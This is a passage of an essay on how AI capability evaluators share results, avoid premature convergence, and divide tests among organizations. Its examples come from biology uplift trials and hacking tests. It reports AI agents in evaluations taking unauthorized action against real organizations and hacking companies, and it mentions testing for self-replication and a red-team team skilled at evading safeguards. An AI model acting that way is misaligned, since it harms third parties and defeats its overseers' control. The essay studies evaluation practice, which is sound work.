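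In Wu's version, a solution is a string of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are over a million possible solutions, each with a score. How much a choice adds to the score depends on K of the other choices. If K is zero, a person can improve each choice separately and eventually reach the best solution. Researchers picture the scores as heights on a landscape, which has a single peak when K is zero. As K rises, the landscape becomes rugged, with many peaks of different heights. Someone who changes one choice at a time and keeps only the improvements then often gets stuck on a low peak.

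For example, suppose an AI agent solves 26 of 85 hacking tasks. With a prompt to plan ahead, it solves only 24, because planning uses up its steps. With more steps but without the prompt, it still solves 26. With both changes, it solves 60. (The last three figures are invented.) A team that tests one change at a time will reject each one and never try them together.

People in Lazer and Friedman's model regularly look at their neighbors' solutions and copy the best one if it is better than their own. Otherwise they change one choice at random and keep the change if it helps. When everyone can see everyone else's solution, the whole group soon copies the best early one and tries small changes to it. When people see only a few neighbors, different parts of the group work on different solutions, so the group improves more slowly but usually ends up with better solutions.

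Here the group goes wrong because people abandon worse solutions that could have led to something better once they see a good one. Every score is accurate, so collecting more data on the same solutions would not help. This differs from Zollman's model, where the group goes wrong because of misleading data.

Wu found a remedy that leaves communication unrestricted. She simulated communities of 100 people. In some, people copied the neighbor with the best solution, and in others they copied a random neighbor whose solution was better than their own. The communities that copied the best ended up with much lower scores when they had more links, while the random copiers kept scoring well. The random copiers were slower, though, and their advantage was less reliable when people copied in every round and had no time to improve their solutions in between. In mixed communities, people who copied the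 best solution did well early and also benefited from what the others found later, so few people have a selfish reason to explore.

A group's connectedness alone does not predict how well it will search. In *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, Grim, Singer and colleagues simulated groups searching landscapes with one broad hill and a slightly higher but much narrower spike. The time a group took to agree roughly tracked the average number of steps between its members. But neither this average nor clustering (how often a person's contacts are also in contact with each other) predicted whether anyone found the spike.

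### Experiments with people

Real people may not copy the way simulated people do, so several teams have tested these ideas in experiments. In Mason, Jones and Goldstone's *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), volunteers guessed numbers, received scores, and saw their neighbors' guesses and scores. When the scores had a single peak, the networks that spread information fastest did best, according to *Mandevillian intelligence*, a later review. When the problem required broad exploration, networks built from local cliques had an advantage.

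A larger study found the opposite on a complex problem. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people, each connected by one of eight networks, searched a map for oil. Groups in networks that spread information quickly did better. Zollman cites this study among experiments that found benefits from limiting information, but Wu and O'Connor correctly list it as evidence against limiting contact.

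Differences in how people copy each other may explain part of the conflict. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reproduced both patterns in simulations. Well-connected groups did better when people followed the most common solution among those they saw, and less connected groups did better when people copied the most successful person.

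Another explanation is that the studies varied clustering as well as speed. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) argue in *Facts and Figuring* that clustering was associated with less exploration in both Lazer and Friedman's simulations and Mason and Watts's experiments. In their own experiment, groups of 16 had to gather facts and then interpret them. People in highly clustered networks found more varied facts, because they could see what others already knew, but came up with less varied theories. Evaluators may therefore benefit from sharing what they have tried, even when it would be better to wait before sharing conclusions.

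The clearest result in favor of less contact comes from an experiment with data scientists. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) recruited 180 of them to choose which variables to include in statistical models. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem. The groups had ten people each, or twenty each in one trial. One problem had 14 variables, which allowed 16,384 possible models. People in the sparse group saw the solutions of four fixed neighbors, while those in the dense group saw the best four solutions in the whole group. In each of 15 rounds, participants could copy a solution or change their own by one variable.

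Sparse groups won all eight trials, and their best solutions were on average 20 percent better than those of dense groups. Only sparse groups found the best possible model, which they did in four trials. People in both kinds of group explored equally often, but those in sparse groups explored around a wider range of solutions.

However, the experimenters built the task to match Lazer and Friedman's assumptions. Participants could see one another's scores and copy solutions, but they could not discuss them, and the software reversed any change that made a score worse. The dense groups also started faster, and after the first round their average solution was 69 percent better than the sparse groups'. In the one trial that Brackbill and Centola describe round by round, most people in the sparse group had beaten the dense group's best solution by round five.

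People who discuss a problem can work together to improve a solution as well as copy one another, and *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models groups that can do both. Sparse networks did better than dense ones when members mostly copied, and worse when they mostly collaborated. If members collaborated for at least one of ten rounds before copying, a fully connected group beat a group arranged in a line on both its best and its average result.

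### Working apart for a while

A group can also limit contact for part of the time. *Collective minds* describes an experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016) in which groups of six had to combine earlier discoveries to make later ones. Some groups worked together throughout, while others worked as three pairs that exchanged members twice. The groups that worked in pairs made more progress. Each pair could develop its own line of discoveries, and the exchanges let people combine them. Complete isolation would have prevented people from combining discoveries across pairs, and *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports simulations in which an intermediate number of links worked best.

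In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of points. Some groups saw one another's routes all the time, some never did, and some did only in certain rounds. People in constant contact had good average results but found the best route less often than people who worked alone. Those with intermittent contact found it about as often as people who worked alone, and their average was about as good as that of people in constant contact. This supports delaying communication more strongly than it supports permanently restricting it.

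Working apart also makes agreement between teams stronger evidence, a benefit that doesn't depend on exploration. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams turn the same observations into images of a black hole. Wu and O'Connor report that the teams worked in isolation, each with its own method, and compared images only at the end. The images were very similar, and this agreement was much better evidence than it would have been if the teams had seen one another's images and adjusted their methods to match.

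Published research shows a similar pattern. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) compared published claims about how drugs affect genes with data from large automated experiments. Among about 2,500 claims with at least two published findings, those from groups of papers with many shared authors and similar methods matched the experimental data less often than those from more independent teams with more varied methods. The study was observational and did not measure who had seen whose results early. The independent teams' advantage may therefore have come from their variety of methods, which teams can keep even if they share everything.

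### How well do evaluators fit the models?

Researchers have used these models in AI research, but no published study seems to apply them to capability testing. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses a rugged landscape and random networks to simulate scientific work that relies on AI. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) puts AI agents in networks like those used with people. It cites work in which language models explored poorly unless researchers changed their prompts, but notes that such findings vary between generations of models. Evaluators who use AI agents to search for better elicitation methods therefore can't assume the agents will explore as people do.

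Evaluators do meet the condition that the group be small. Under the assumptions behind the 1/(N − 1) rule, four teams that share everything would abandon a better method up to 29 percent of the time (the rule is less exact for such a small group). But restricting who talks to whom can do little for four teams, because changing a complete network to a cycle removes only two of its six links. To stay independent, the teams would have to stop sharing altogether for a time.

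Whether testers have too little data depends on the test. In simulations with ten people, the Zollman effect disappeared with 1,000 trials, enough to clearly separate success rates of 52.5 and 47.5 percent. About 60 trials separate rates of 60 and 40 percent equally well. A team that runs 40 hacking tasks ten times each has 400 results, so sharing them carries little risk. Red teamers in biology may try each scenario only once, which may be too little data. Testers need less data when elicitation methods differ greatly, as when GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks with one method and 79 with another.

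However, a large sample doesn't protect against a broken tool that affects every attempt. Elicitation may also be a rugged problem, where small changes can't improve some solutions even though much better ones exist. In that case, even accurate scores could lead everyone to copy the same scaffolding too early.

Deadlines are a strong reason not to use sparse networks. If one round of testing and analysis takes three or four days, a team with three weeks gets five to seven rounds. In Brackbill and Centola's experiment, the dense groups were ahead after the first round, and some evaluators will have to report after about one round.

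Evaluators lose less from assigned exploration than most scientists do, because new models keep arriving. For each new model, one team could retry a method that the others have dropped, while the other teams work on whatever looks best and everyone shares results. If the method fails again, the group loses a few weeks of one team's work. If it succeeds, the others can start using it before the model is released, without anyone having withheld results.

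## Has AI testing settled on an answer too soon?

If evaluators give up on questions too early, some of their past answers should turn out to have been wrong. But a changed answer doesn't prove that they gave up too early, because AI models keep improving. Testers who found no dangerous capabilities in 2023 may have been right about the models they had then.

An early answer may have been wrong when testers gave it, it may have been right until newer models made it outdated, or the evidence may still be too weak to tell. It is a case of premature convergence only if it was wrong at the time and led people to stop looking. The best example to check is whether language models help people cause biological harm, because several teams have returned to that question since 2023.

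### Two small studies in 2024

In January 2024 the research institute RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). It describes an exercise in which twelve teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The teams with AI averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for the teams without it.

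Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could help with. Twelve teams are too few to support that. The published scores are compatible with anything between a loss of about 1.25 points with AI and a gain of 0.8, and the difference would have had to be about 1.4 points or more for a study of this size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Three extra teams all had AI. One, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all, though fewer experts scored its plan. Another, with little knowledge of biology or AI, scored 1.25, the lowest. Elicitation was also weak, because one of the two models refused many questions and its users went back to search engines.

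OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) the same month, a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students each did five written tasks. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25.

Neither gain was statistically significant once OpenAI had corrected for making many comparisons. It made fifty, across five measures, five tasks and two groups. That many comparisons will probably produce a few differences by chance, so the usual correction divides the threshold for significance by fifty, from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at that, because it would not have needed the correction. It also pointed out that these methods guard against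 false alarms, when missing a danger may be worse. With 100 people, the study could detect only very large effects.

The question is still undecided for the models of 2023, and it may stay that way, since few people have a reason to test such old models again. But the two studies did not end research on the subject. OpenAI knew about RAND's result but did not simply defer to it, as it would have in an information cascade. It tested individuals instead of teams, gave the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, and concluded that this version might help experts somewhat. Two months later, Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody should treat either study as conclusive. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, then announced work with OpenAI that would go beyond written tasks.

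### Safeguards before proof

Developers did not treat the early results as final either. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not yet determined whether the model was capable enough to need them. The safeguards included software that monitors conversations and blocks help with biological and similar weapons.

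OpenAI made a similar choice two months later for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It rated the agent "High" for biological and chemical risk, a rating meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It chose the rating because it thought enough small improvements could together bring a model past the threshold, even though each recent model had been only slightly better than the one before. It gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

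These decisions made it less dangerous to be wrong about the underlying question. If a developer adds safeguards only after someone proves that a model is dangerous, a test too small to detect the danger will leave the model unprotected. The drawback of adding them early is that they sometimes block legitimate biologists.

People don't seem to have lost interest in the answer, even though developers had already adopted safeguards. Anthropic said it might relax its safeguards if further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, partly funded the largest laboratory trial so far, which began a month after Anthropic's announcement.

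### Two trials with opposite results

In that trial, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to teach themselves a series of tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

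Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In a companion study, specialists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted that 27 percent would finish with AI and 12 percent without.

Because so few people finished, the trial could not reliably detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, Hong and colleagues would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. There were signs that AI helped a little. When they broke the tasks into 22 steps, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the step in 21 cases. After seeing the low completion rates, they also devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible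 range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in the laboratory, but not against a modest one.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems that could be solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts on three of the four problem sets that the experts had tried without AI.

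This study had weaknesses that the laboratory trial did not. Ten participants did most of the written problems, switching between working with and without AI, while the other 47 typically did one task each. Still, even the low end of the estimate is 2.6 times, which is too large to blame on chance. So by mid-2025, newer models had made OpenAI's finding of a mild effect out of date for written problems.

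Both studies used models from the same few months, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so their results differed mostly because the participants had different tasks. Evaluators might have concluded from the computer study alone that novices were close to being dangerous, or from the laboratory trial alone that AI hardly mattered. Both studies suggest that participants did not elicit all the help the models could give. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, and in the laboratory, 40 percent of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work.

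### Why the novices failed

In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the laboratory trial wrote that its result had surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's predictions. They may have converged partly because of the evidence and partly because they copied one another.

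One explanation for the result was that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only from practice and can't easily learn from text. If this was the main obstacle, better chatbots would not help novices much. The trial's data seemed to fit this explanation. In one task, participants had to work out which materials to use, which they could do entirely at a computer, and then carry out the procedure by hand. In Hong and colleagues' data, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials, but only 12 completed the task.

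In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones. In their last attempts, 27 people in the AI group used the wrong materials, and four more used the right materials with the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was 41 percent instead of 21 percent. The models had often given bad advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

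The 41 percent may be too high as an estimate for novices in general, because people who chose the right materials may also have been better with their hands. It also covers only the group with AI, so we can't use it to estimate how much further ahead of the other group that group would have been with good advice. But it shows that lack of practice was not the only obstacle.

The trial's main result was probably right for the models of mid-2025, but it may not hold for newer ones. No one seems to have published a repeat with models from 2026. The explanation based on tacit knowledge was at least partly wrong from the start, which makes it the closest thing to premature convergence in this history. But the field never agreed on it. Others had argued from the beginning that the models were not good enough yet, and Hong and colleagues had themselves reported that the models often recommended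 the wrong materials. The argument continues, and in October 2026 *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* warned biosecurity professionals against relying on the tacit knowledge explanation. Jia, Bostock and Mak, who wrote it, also work with SecureBio, so their paper is not an independent second opinion.

The explanation was corrected less than nine months after the trial's publication, and only because outside researchers could read the notebooks and transcripts. The success rates would have been the same whether people had clumsy hands or bad instructions. In 2024, sharing code and transcripts with two other institutes similarly revealed that Singapore's testers had lowered a model's math score with their own software. In both cases sharing exposed a mistake, a benefit that Zollman's model leaves out.

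### Settling on the same few tests

A field can also converge on one way of measuring, and then any flaw in that method affects everyone's answers. AI researchers did this long before they tested for dangerous capabilities. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets machine learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. They found that researchers working on the same kind of task increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets, and that a few elite institutions had created much of what the field used.

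SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI released it in 2024 as a carefully checked version of an older benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

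These two faults differ under the three-way test. Models learned the problems over time, so a score from 2024 may have been sound even if a score from 2026 was not. The faulty checks had been there since the benchmark's release, and everyone who used them underestimated what models could do. This is a case of a field settling too early on a flawed test, although the test measured ordinary programming. Publishing the benchmark let anyone look for faults, but it also let developers collect the problems as training data.

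In biology, the same few tests and organizations appear repeatedly. When OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent in 2025, it listed seven kinds of evidence. SecureBio had written the questions for one and carried out another, and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, had helped with two more. Gryphon had also written the tasks for OpenAI's 2024 study. SecureBio's assessment included its Virology Capabilities Test, and OpenAI also used an adapted version of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. Zhang and colleagues used the same virology test, three other SecureBio tests and the collection that includes ProtocolQA. Hong and colleagues used the virology test and ProtocolQA to choose which AI models to give their participants.

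A mistake in the virology test could therefore have affected a developer's risk rating, a study of novices at computers and the design of a laboratory trial. These tests are also all limited because nobody has to do anything by hand. This matters because, in the laboratory trial, models that outscored most virologists on written questions did not noticeably help novices finish the work.

But these are only three examples, and the people involved overlap, so they can't show how common the reliance is. The shared tests also didn't settle OpenAI's rating. ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on SecureBio's virology questions, but OpenAI still gave it the higher rating, partly because it did better on tasks that required searching through many sources. The tests are also losing influence as models improve. According to the METR post, developers could once rule out danger by showing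 that models did worse than experts, but models now beat experts on most of these tests. A high score doesn't show whether a novice could use the model to do harm.

### Questions that nobody reopened

The record contains no clear case in which a wrong answer about a dangerous capability stopped people from testing for it. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because we can recognize a wrong answer only if someone checks it again, and nobody does when people have settled on it too soon. As an invented example, suppose evaluators had wrongly dropped five questions, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of being reopened. The chance that none of the five mistakes had come to light would be 33 percent.

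Biological uplift is also a poor place to look for neglected questions, because governments, developers and journalists have followed it so closely that someone would probably have challenged a mistaken answer. If a team had dropped a less prominent test after two failures, it would have had no reason to publish anything, and critics would not have known to object.

Even within biology, there seems to be too little testing of how much AI helps experts. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 helped experts more than students, although the experts had a version that refused less. In 2025, seven specialists who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it would be especially useful to people who already had laboratory experience. Yet both large studies published in February 2026 recruited novices. One reason may be that OpenAI's threshold for a "High" rating is about novices, so studying them bears directly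 on whether a model gets that rating. The METR post urges researchers to start studying expert teams now, since experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when they are attempting something new.

The lack of such studies may reflect a shortage of staff rather than a belief that the question is settled. The same post says that the trial with novices should have happened earlier, and attributes the delay to the work involved, which took four people more than a year. To know which explanation is right, outsiders would need the evaluators' records of which tests they planned, which they dropped, and why.

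## Which organizations should specialize in which tests?

An evaluator with six staff could not both run a laboratory trial like the one with novices and build good hacking tests, so most small evaluators have to specialize in one subject. It is less obvious that only one organization should cover each subject.

### What a specialist gains

Specialization makes better use of rare experts. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a January 2025 memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, notes that few people are good at designing tests of biological risk. If three evaluators each hire one such person, none of them has a second expert to check the questions the first one writes. An evaluator that hires all three can have one write the questions, another try to answer them and the third grade the answers.

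Some tests also need facilities that few organizations can afford. For hacking, these are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI first adapted public hacking puzzles, then built its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and included little of the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI's ranges have several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software. A new team would probably start with the same puzzles and run into the same limits, so AISI's experience is useful in addition to its ranges.

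Cyber ranges soon go out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models have already beaten the hardest one AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). An evaluator that wants to measure the best models has to keep building harder networks, and it would be wasteful for five organizations to do this separately.

Government testers may also know things about real attackers that they cannot share. Thurnherr and colleagues write that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible if the material is among the most sensitive. But they warn against exaggerating how often testers need classified material. In much biology testing, testers check whether a model can explain a laboratory method or work out why an experiment failed, which requires no classified information.

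### Matching tests to organizations

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to develop a test:

- A government institute develops it alone. The institute can use classified material and is independent of AI companies, but the work is expensive and does nothing to build up outside evaluators.
- A government institute develops it with outside experts under contract. This adds specialist knowledge, but also the cost of coordination.
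- Outside groups develop it with grants from governments or companies. They can try unusual methods and repeat one another's work, but the funder has less control over quality.
- The AI company develops it. The company has the expertise and can do the work cheaply, but it benefits from a reassuring result.

One way to choose an organization to develop a test has two steps. The first is to find out which organizations have the skills, money, classified material and model access that the test requires. The second is to ask which of them can work quickly and are independent enough for the harm at stake. If an organization has a conflict of interest, outsiders should at least be able to tell whether its test works.

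Biology is too broad to assign to one organization because its tests require different expertise and access. Developing a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require classified information, government weapons experts and deep access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues would leave this to government institutes. An uplift study based on public information needs biologists but not classified information or special access. For such studies, Thurnherr and colleagues would have governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps require AI companies to develop tests that others can check.

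The memo assumes that an uplift study would be fairly cheap to develop. Running one is expensive, as the trial with 153 novices showed, so a small group with a grant might be able to design a study but not run it.

Thurnherr and colleagues make the same recommendation for hacking tests in which people without access to a model's inner workings try to get dangerous help from it. Many people outside government understand computer security, and most of what they need to know is not classified. But the memo's criteria leave out the ability to contain a model during a test. That ability matters much more now that models have attacked real companies during their developers' tests, and requiring it would rule out some of the small groups that the memo would fund.

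The memo has no example about autonomous action, such as a model copying itself to another server or finishing a long project without help. Little of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the strongest reason for leaving this testing to governments doesn't apply. Testers need to know how to build AI agents and to see which tools and permissions the developer gives its models. The developer best meets these requirements, but it has the most to lose if a test finds a dangerous capability. The criteria therefore seem to favor an outside evaluator working inside the company, as METR does at Anthropic, along with company tests whose transcripts outsiders can read.

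Three of the memo's authors work at SecureBio, Apollo Research and AISI, which could all gain from a larger role for institutes and outside groups. Its reasoning is therefore worth checking for each test, and the two steps make that fairly easy.

### How far evaluators already divide the work

Countries could also divide testing among their institutes, perhaps by region or theme. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI observatory, suggests this but does not work it out in detail. The article does not represent the views of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

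Dividing tests by region works well when results depend on the place, such as whether a model's safeguards work in Korean or Swahili. A model's ability to break into a network is much the same in Nairobi and Tokyo, so regional institutes that all tested it would mostly duplicate each other's work. Dividing tests by theme avoids this, but each institute then has to rely on the others' results. The article mentions obstacles including commercial and military secrecy, different legal mandates and unequal technical skill.

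Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading AI companies could run the most critical tests for the rest. AISI did something like this in the spring of 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

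The international network of institutes has ten members, according to UK AISI, but they don't seem to have permanently divided the subjects among themselves. The closest they came was the joint exercise of July 2025, which had one part on hacking and another on fraud and leaks of private data. AISI itself is a generalist, and its blog covers hacking, chemistry and biology, self-replication, sabotage, and the influence of AI on people.

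Private evaluators are more specialized. SecureBio works on biology, Apollo on scheming and METR mostly on autonomy, while Irregular, a security company, has worked with AISI on hacking tests. They seem to have chosen these subjects themselves rather than followed a common plan. The European Commission divided the work more deliberately in 2025, when it invited bids for evaluations in separate lots, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, one for cyberattacks and one for loss of control. A different contractor could win each lot.

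The United States has given hacking tests to its security agencies. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which ordered a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that agencies must develop a classified process for measuring hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough for the framework to cover. The developers of those models may then give the government up to 30 days of access before a wider release.

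A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* adds that the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency design the framework, while the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, is only consulted. This is specialization based on classified knowledge, which makes sense if the NSA knows more than anyone else about real attacks.

The White House's AI testing framework is hard for other evaluators to plan around because it is secret. The White House finished the framework in August without explaining what it would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). An outside team therefore can't tell whether its own hacking tests duplicate the NSA's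 or fill a gap.

### What falls between specialties

In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information about them. The answer affects whether restricting access to such tools does any good. AISI has people who know about both biology and software, while a biology group might lack the skill to run coding agents and a software group might never think of the question.

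The number of such combinations grows quickly. Five specialties make ten pairs, and any pair may involve a danger that neither specialist considers its responsibility. If each evaluator works on only one subject, someone still has to be responsible for testing the pairs.

Full specialization also leaves everyone dependent on one team's judgment. That team picks the tasks, decides how hard to work on elicitation and interprets the scores. If only one of the two institutes that disagreed about o1's hacking ability had tested the model, readers would have had no reason to doubt that institute's conclusion. A group that tests for a single danger may also come to overrate it, since the group's funding depends on other people's concern about that danger.

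### When the specialist stops

Thurnherr and colleagues, concerned about budget cuts, warn that a government institute could become a "single point of failure". AISI's hacking tests stopped in 2026 for a different reason. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents in one of those tests took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in July.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, AISI restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them before resuming most of its testing. Several of its teams worked on these changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so the pause may have slowed other work too. But on September 28 AISI still published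 a study of how GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated attacks.

Developers did not wait. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

CAISI was the obvious substitute, since it had tested Kimi K3 with AISI that summer, but it is much smaller. The Star put CAISI's 2026 budget at about $10 million and the British government's backing for AISI at about $480 million, though the British figure may cover several years. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that it had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. The public might therefore not have found out even if the center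 did fill in for AISI.

The same is true of the NSA, which may have tested the September models under the new framework. The developers could have done more of the testing themselves, but they had similar problems. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Greenberg reports in *OpenAI Pauses AI Training Following Security Breaches* that OpenAI slowed some of its training for two weeks in August to improve security. Other institutes and private firms could have run public hacking puzzles, but AISI had paused the tests that were hardest to run safely. A substitute would have needed to arrange its own ranges, strong containment and access to unreleased models before the pause began.

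During the pause, AISI also nearly lost its access to new models. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold theirs from AISI until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The US government dropped the request in October, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). AISI could do little about the request because it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). If countries divided testing by theme, one government could cut off model access for the institute that all the others relied on.

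### One team or two?

The alternative to full specialization is a lead team in each area and a smaller second team from another organization. The second team takes some staff from the lead team, and a simple calculation shows when it is worth having.

Suppose three evaluators have twelve staff each, and there are three areas to cover. Under full specialization, each evaluator puts all twelve people on its own area. Under the alternative, each puts nine people on the area it leads and three on an area that another evaluator leads. Let the chance that a team of n people finds a real capability follow Kitcher's return function:

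0.8(1 − e^(−0.2n))

In this example, which uses invented figures, the ceiling of 0.8 means that each team has a 20 percent chance of a blind spot that makes it miss the capability, however hard it works. A team of twelve finds the capability with probability 0.73, a team of nine with 0.67 and a team of three with 0.36. If the two smaller teams' misses are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.33 × 0.64, or 0.79.

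| Situation | Twelve people in one team | Nine in a lead team, three in a second |
|---|---|---|
| The teams have separate blind spots | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| The teams share the same blind spot | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Separate blind spots, and each team stops for two months a year at unrelated times | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Separate blind spots, but a team needs twelve people to work at full strength | 0.80 | 0.72 |

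If the teams share a blind spot, putting three people in a second team instead of the lead team neither helps nor hurts, because with this return function they add as much in either team. In practice it would hurt somewhat, because the second team has to set up its own software and learn the subject.

The last row uses Kitcher's S-shaped function, in which small teams achieve little. Taking three people from the lead team then weakens it more than the second team can make up for, so full specialization is better. This remains true if each team also stops for two months a year, with chances of 0.67 for one team and 0.61 for two.

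The third row probably understates the value of a second team during a pause. While the lead team is stopped, full specialization leaves nobody testing, but a second team of three still has a 36 percent chance of finding a capability. If the second team already has access, software and containment, its organization can also move more people to it. But if an incident exposes a weakness in the way everyone tests, both teams may have to stop. AISI described its own incident as one of several across the sector, so the second team should have a different test environment as well as different tasks.

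The choice therefore depends on how small a team can be and still do useful work, how much the two teams' blind spots overlap, and whether the same event would stop both. Of these, evaluators know the most about the minimum team size, which varies by test.

In hacking tests, a team of three can learn a lot from short automated tasks, so it is worth having a second team with its own tasks. Long attacks on a cyber range take more resources to duplicate, so the second team may have to settle for reading the lead team's transcripts.

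Laboratory trials need a large team. The trial with 153 novices was already too small to detect a moderate effect reliably, and two trials half its size would each have been even less reliable. It is better to run one large trial and have a small second team review the evidence, as three researchers later did with the novices' notebooks and chats. For tests that use classified material, the second team would need security clearance, so it would probably have to come from another agency or an allied government.

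In autonomy testing, access may matter more than staff size. A second team of three people could read transcripts or rerun some of the tasks, but only if the developer gave it access to the same model and tools as the lead team.

An evaluator with six staff can hardly spare anyone for a second subject. Larger generalists such as AISI are better placed to provide second teams in several areas, while small groups each lead in one. AISI is already among the leaders in hacking, so that area would need a second team from elsewhere. If AISI had to stop again, several areas would lose their second team at once, but their lead teams could carry on.

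## What should evaluators tell one another, and when?

A lead team and a second team working in the same area can avoid both accidental duplication and copied mistakes by sharing some kinds of information early and others later.

| What teams can share | Benefit | Danger | Best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is testing what | Teams avoid accidental duplication and notice gaps | A sudden change of plan can give away a result | Before testing, and whenever plans change |
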